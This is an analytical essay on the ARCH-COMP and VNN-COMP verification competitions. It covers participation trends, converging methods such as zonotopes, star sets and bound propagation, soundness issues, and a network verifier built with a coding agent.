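They also describe a test with two nearly identical problems, one safe and one unsafe. For the thermostat, whose temperature can reach exactly 22 degrees, the limit could be 22.01 degrees in the safe problem and 21.99 in the unsafe one. If a tool gets both right with the same settings, it has overestimated the maximum by less than 0.01 degrees and hasn't missed the states above 21.99. In the 2026 report on linear systems, Althoff and colleagues include two presumably unsafe versions of a spacecraft problem and ask developers to keep the settings they used for the safe ones.

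### Entrants since 2017

The table shows how many tools entered each of four ARCH-COMP categories. A dash means the category wasn't held. The figures up to 2023 come from Abate and colleagues, and the later ones from the abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH-COMP24*, *ARCH25* and *ARCH26*.

| Category | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
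| Piecewise constant | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | – | 5 | – | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Linear | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nonlinear | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Neural controllers | – | – | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The piecewise-constant category covers the class of automata that HyTech could analyse exactly. The number of tools in the linear category in 2018 is uncertain, because the abstract of *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* gives a total of nine but lists ten.

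Participation in the competition fell sharply only for linear systems, where the number of tools dropped from eight to two between 2020 and 2022. Another category, for tools that search for violations by simulation, grew from one entrant in 2017 to eight in 2023.

### Why only two linear tools remain

One possible explanation is that the tools' methods had converged, so separate tools were no longer needed. SpaceEx and XSpeed used support functions, and CORA used zonotopes. CORA and JuliaReach, the two remaining tools, now offer both, so they include the main methods of several departed tools. In 2026 JuliaReach used five algorithms, two based on support functions and three on zonotopes or their generalisations. It can also read SpaceEx's model files.

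CORA and JuliaReach still perform very differently. On the largest version of the powertrain problem, JuliaReach took 0.009 seconds and CORA took 227. The reported results for the spacecraft problem include times for all 11 versions with CORA and for seven with JuliaReach. The organisers also generated random systems that the developers had not seen, so the developers could not tune their tools to them by hand. CORA solved these with up to 5,000 variables, while JuliaReach had no result for 500 or more. Even if people had entered tools only to find the fastest program, there would still have been room for others, because neither tool was best on every problem.

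The other explanation is that developers turned to other work. Hylaa last entered in 2020, by which time Stanley Bak, one of its developers, was working on the neural network verifier nnenum. He helped organise VNN-COMP in 2021. SpaceEx last entered the linear category in 2021, but Goran Frehse, who led its development, still co-edits the proceedings that publish ARCH-COMP's results. XSpeed left the linear category after 2020 and now competes in the piecewise-constant one. None of these departures followed a demonstration that the tool's method had failed.

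There is less evidence about funding. Althoff and colleagues acknowledge a German research grant for CORA's developers. They acknowledge two Danish grants for JuliaReach's developers, along with Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software. Both remaining tools thus had money to pay people to work on them, but the reports don't explain why other tools left or whether their grants had ended.

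Both explanations probably contributed. Once several tools used similar methods, the field lost little when one disappeared, and a tool lasted as long as someone maintained it.

The nonlinear category fits this account, because no single method dominates it and the number of tools has stayed at five or six since 2018, even as the tools themselves have changed. Flow* and Immler's Isabelle/HOL solver last entered in 2020, KeYmaera X joined in 2022, and PRoTECT joined in 2026 with barrier certificates. Flow* is still used as a component of CROWN-Reach.

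### When the exact-polyhedra tools left

PHAVer and PHAVerLite last competed in 2022, in the category covered by Bu, Frehse and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*. The category wasn't held in 2023, and neither tool returned in 2024. Frehse, who developed PHAVer, and Enea Zaffanella, a developer of PHAVerLite, co-wrote the 2022 report but not the next one, so the tools and these two developers left the competition at the same time.

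They also had a strong competitor in BACH, which lists possible sequences of modes and checks each with a linear program, without computing the whole reachable set. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for runs of up to 30 jumps, BACH checked a robot controller with 24,976 modes in 0.48 seconds and a clock-synchronisation protocol with more than four million modes in 0.18 seconds.

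But a limit of 30 jumps makes the question easier. If an exact-polyhedra tool runs until it finds no new states, as HyTech did with the thermostat, its proof covers any number of jumps. BACH's short run times don't show that it could replace PHAVer for proofs of that kind.

XSpeed and SAT-Reach, the other two entrants in 2024, also had difficulty with uncertain rates. They require exact equations, so their developers replaced a condition such as 0.9 ≤ x′ ≤ 1.1 with x′ = c, where c is an unknown constant between 0.9 and 1.1. The original condition allows a clock to run at 0.9 in one mode and at 1.1 in the next. The replacement allows this only if c can change at jumps, and Bu and colleagues mention only a condition on its initial value. A "safe" answer for the new model may therefore not cover every run of the original. HyTech and PHAVer handled such intervals directly, so the category lost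 some soundness as well as a method when the exact tools left.

### More network verifiers, fewer methods

VNN-COMP grew from 7 ranked tools in 2025 to 13 in 2026. The table shows the eight with the highest scores in 2026. The best possible score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026, when there were more benchmarks. The 2025 scores are from the evaluation without a tolerance for counterexamples. Star sets, which NNV and n2v use, are zonotopes with added linear constraints.

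| Tool | Main method | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 | Problems solved in 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| vibecheck | linear bounds, branch and bound, several others | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with computed bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
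| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| Bright | linear bounds, branch and bound | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes | – | 984.5 | 1,677 |

Kaulen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best tools "seem to converge" on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. Ladner and colleagues reported in 2026 that the best tools again used this approach. Tools using other methods still hold several of the lower places in the ranking.

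The new tools mostly add to the convergence. Of the six that joined in 2026, Bright reimplements published bound-propagation techniques, SuperSimple uses α,β-CROWN's library for computing bounds, and Agate propagates intervals and splits the input box. So the number of tools nearly doubled while the variety of methods grew much less. In ARCH-COMP's linear category, the number of tools fell, but each remaining tool contains several methods. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of convergence in either field.

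SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, helps to show why branch and bound wins. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties safe to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A simple search thus finds most of the known counterexamples, but most of the proofs need a more powerful method. This suggests that the leading tools use branch and bound because it works, not just because other tools use it.

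The rules also influence which methods win. A tool gets 10 points for a "safe" answer whether or not it controls rounding or can produce a certificate. Since 2025, answering faster within the time limit has earned no extra points, so a developer could have the tool use any remaining time to write a certificate. But hard problems leave no time to spare, and certificates earn no points.

### A verifier written by a coding agent

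Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University took second place in 2026 with vibecheck. They built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The tool's name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI writes the code.

The tool combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming with a GPU solver that splits the problem into cases, the only part Wehbe and Bak describe as possibly new. vibecheck solved just 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. It also did far better than nnenum, an older tool from the same team that came eleventh with 1,378 problems solved, but that comparison is uneven because nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks and ran without a GPU.

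The organisers recorded no wrong answers for vibecheck, which is encouraging, especially since some of the benchmarks had known answers. But for most of its 1,947 "safe" answers, the only check was that no other tool had found a valid counterexample.

Tools could converge further as they become easier to build, because an agent can quickly reimplement published methods and the competition's scores show which ones to copy. vibecheck's list of techniques fits this pattern. It was also built under favourable conditions, since the benchmarks give clear feedback on every change and Bak had already built verifiers in both fields. Its success doesn't show that someone without this experience could do the same.

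It could also make the field more robust. A newly written program wouldn't necessarily contain a bug like the average-pooling bug that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared, so its agreement with an older tool would be better evidence that a result is correct. This benefit would be smaller if the agent had learned from the older tool's code and repeated its mistakes.

Reducing development work might matter most for methods that have lost their maintainers. If an agent can help two people write a leading network verifier in two months, updating PHAVerLite or Hylaa for a new competition may no longer require a long-term research group. Nobody has yet shown that this works in ARCH-COMP, where problems have no common file format and an agent would get less automatic feedback.

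### Tools, sets and people in both fields

CORA began as a tool for hybrid systems, joined ARCH-COMP's neural-controller category in 2022, and came fourth and sixth in the last two editions of VNN-COMP. NNV entered the neural-controller category every year from 2019 to 2025. Its developers did not enter it there in 2026, but they still entered it in VNN-COMP, along with n2v, a new version written in Python. Bound propagation moved in the opposite direction when CROWN-Reach joined ARCH-COMP in 2024. Huan Zhang and Xiangru Zhong, who lead the α,β-CROWN team, co-wrote that year's report on neural controllers.

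Tools in both fields also have to cut sets along linear constraints, which explains why star sets are useful in both. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and a tool needs only the part of this square where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. This inequality could be the condition for switching modes in a hybrid system or for a ReLU to be active in a network. The result is a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

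A triangle isn't a zonotope, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre. The smallest upright box around the triangle is the original square, so a tool that stored this box would gain nothing from the cut. A star set describes the triangle exactly by keeping the square's centre and generators and adding the condition that the two multipliers sum to at least zero. But finding the largest value of an output then requires solving a linear program, whereas for a zonotope it only requires adding up absolute values.

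Hylaa used star sets for linear systems, and NNV, nnenum, n2v and vibecheck use them for neural networks. CORA uses constrained zonotopes, which are closely related to star sets, at some of the mode switches in ARCH-COMP's linear benchmarks. In a deep network, each ReLU that could be active or inactive can split a star set in two, just as a switching condition can multiply the number of flowpipes.

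Several researchers work on both competitions. Taylor Johnson has led ARCH-COMP's repeatability evaluation, helps organise VNN-COMP and works on NNV. Matthias Althoff leads CORA's development and co-edits the ARCH proceedings, and Tobias Ladner, from the same university, is one of two lead authors on the 2026 VNN-COMP report. Ben Wooding, first author of the PRoTECT paper, also works on NNV and helped organise VNN-COMP in 2026.

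None of them uses the competition reports to compare the histories of the two fields. The closest is the paper by Abate and colleagues, including Althoff and Johnson, but it compares hybrid systems with ordinary software. Software competitions can test tools on problems the participants haven't seen and use a referee program to check the evidence for each answer. The paper lists the obstacles to doing this for hybrid systems, including the difficulty of checking certificates. Johnson also co-wrote the VNN-COMP reports that name mandatory proofs of "safe" answers as a longer-term goal. The two positions are compatible because a program can check a safety proof for a ReLU network using only exact arithmetic, but no algorithm can check every invariant of a hybrid system.
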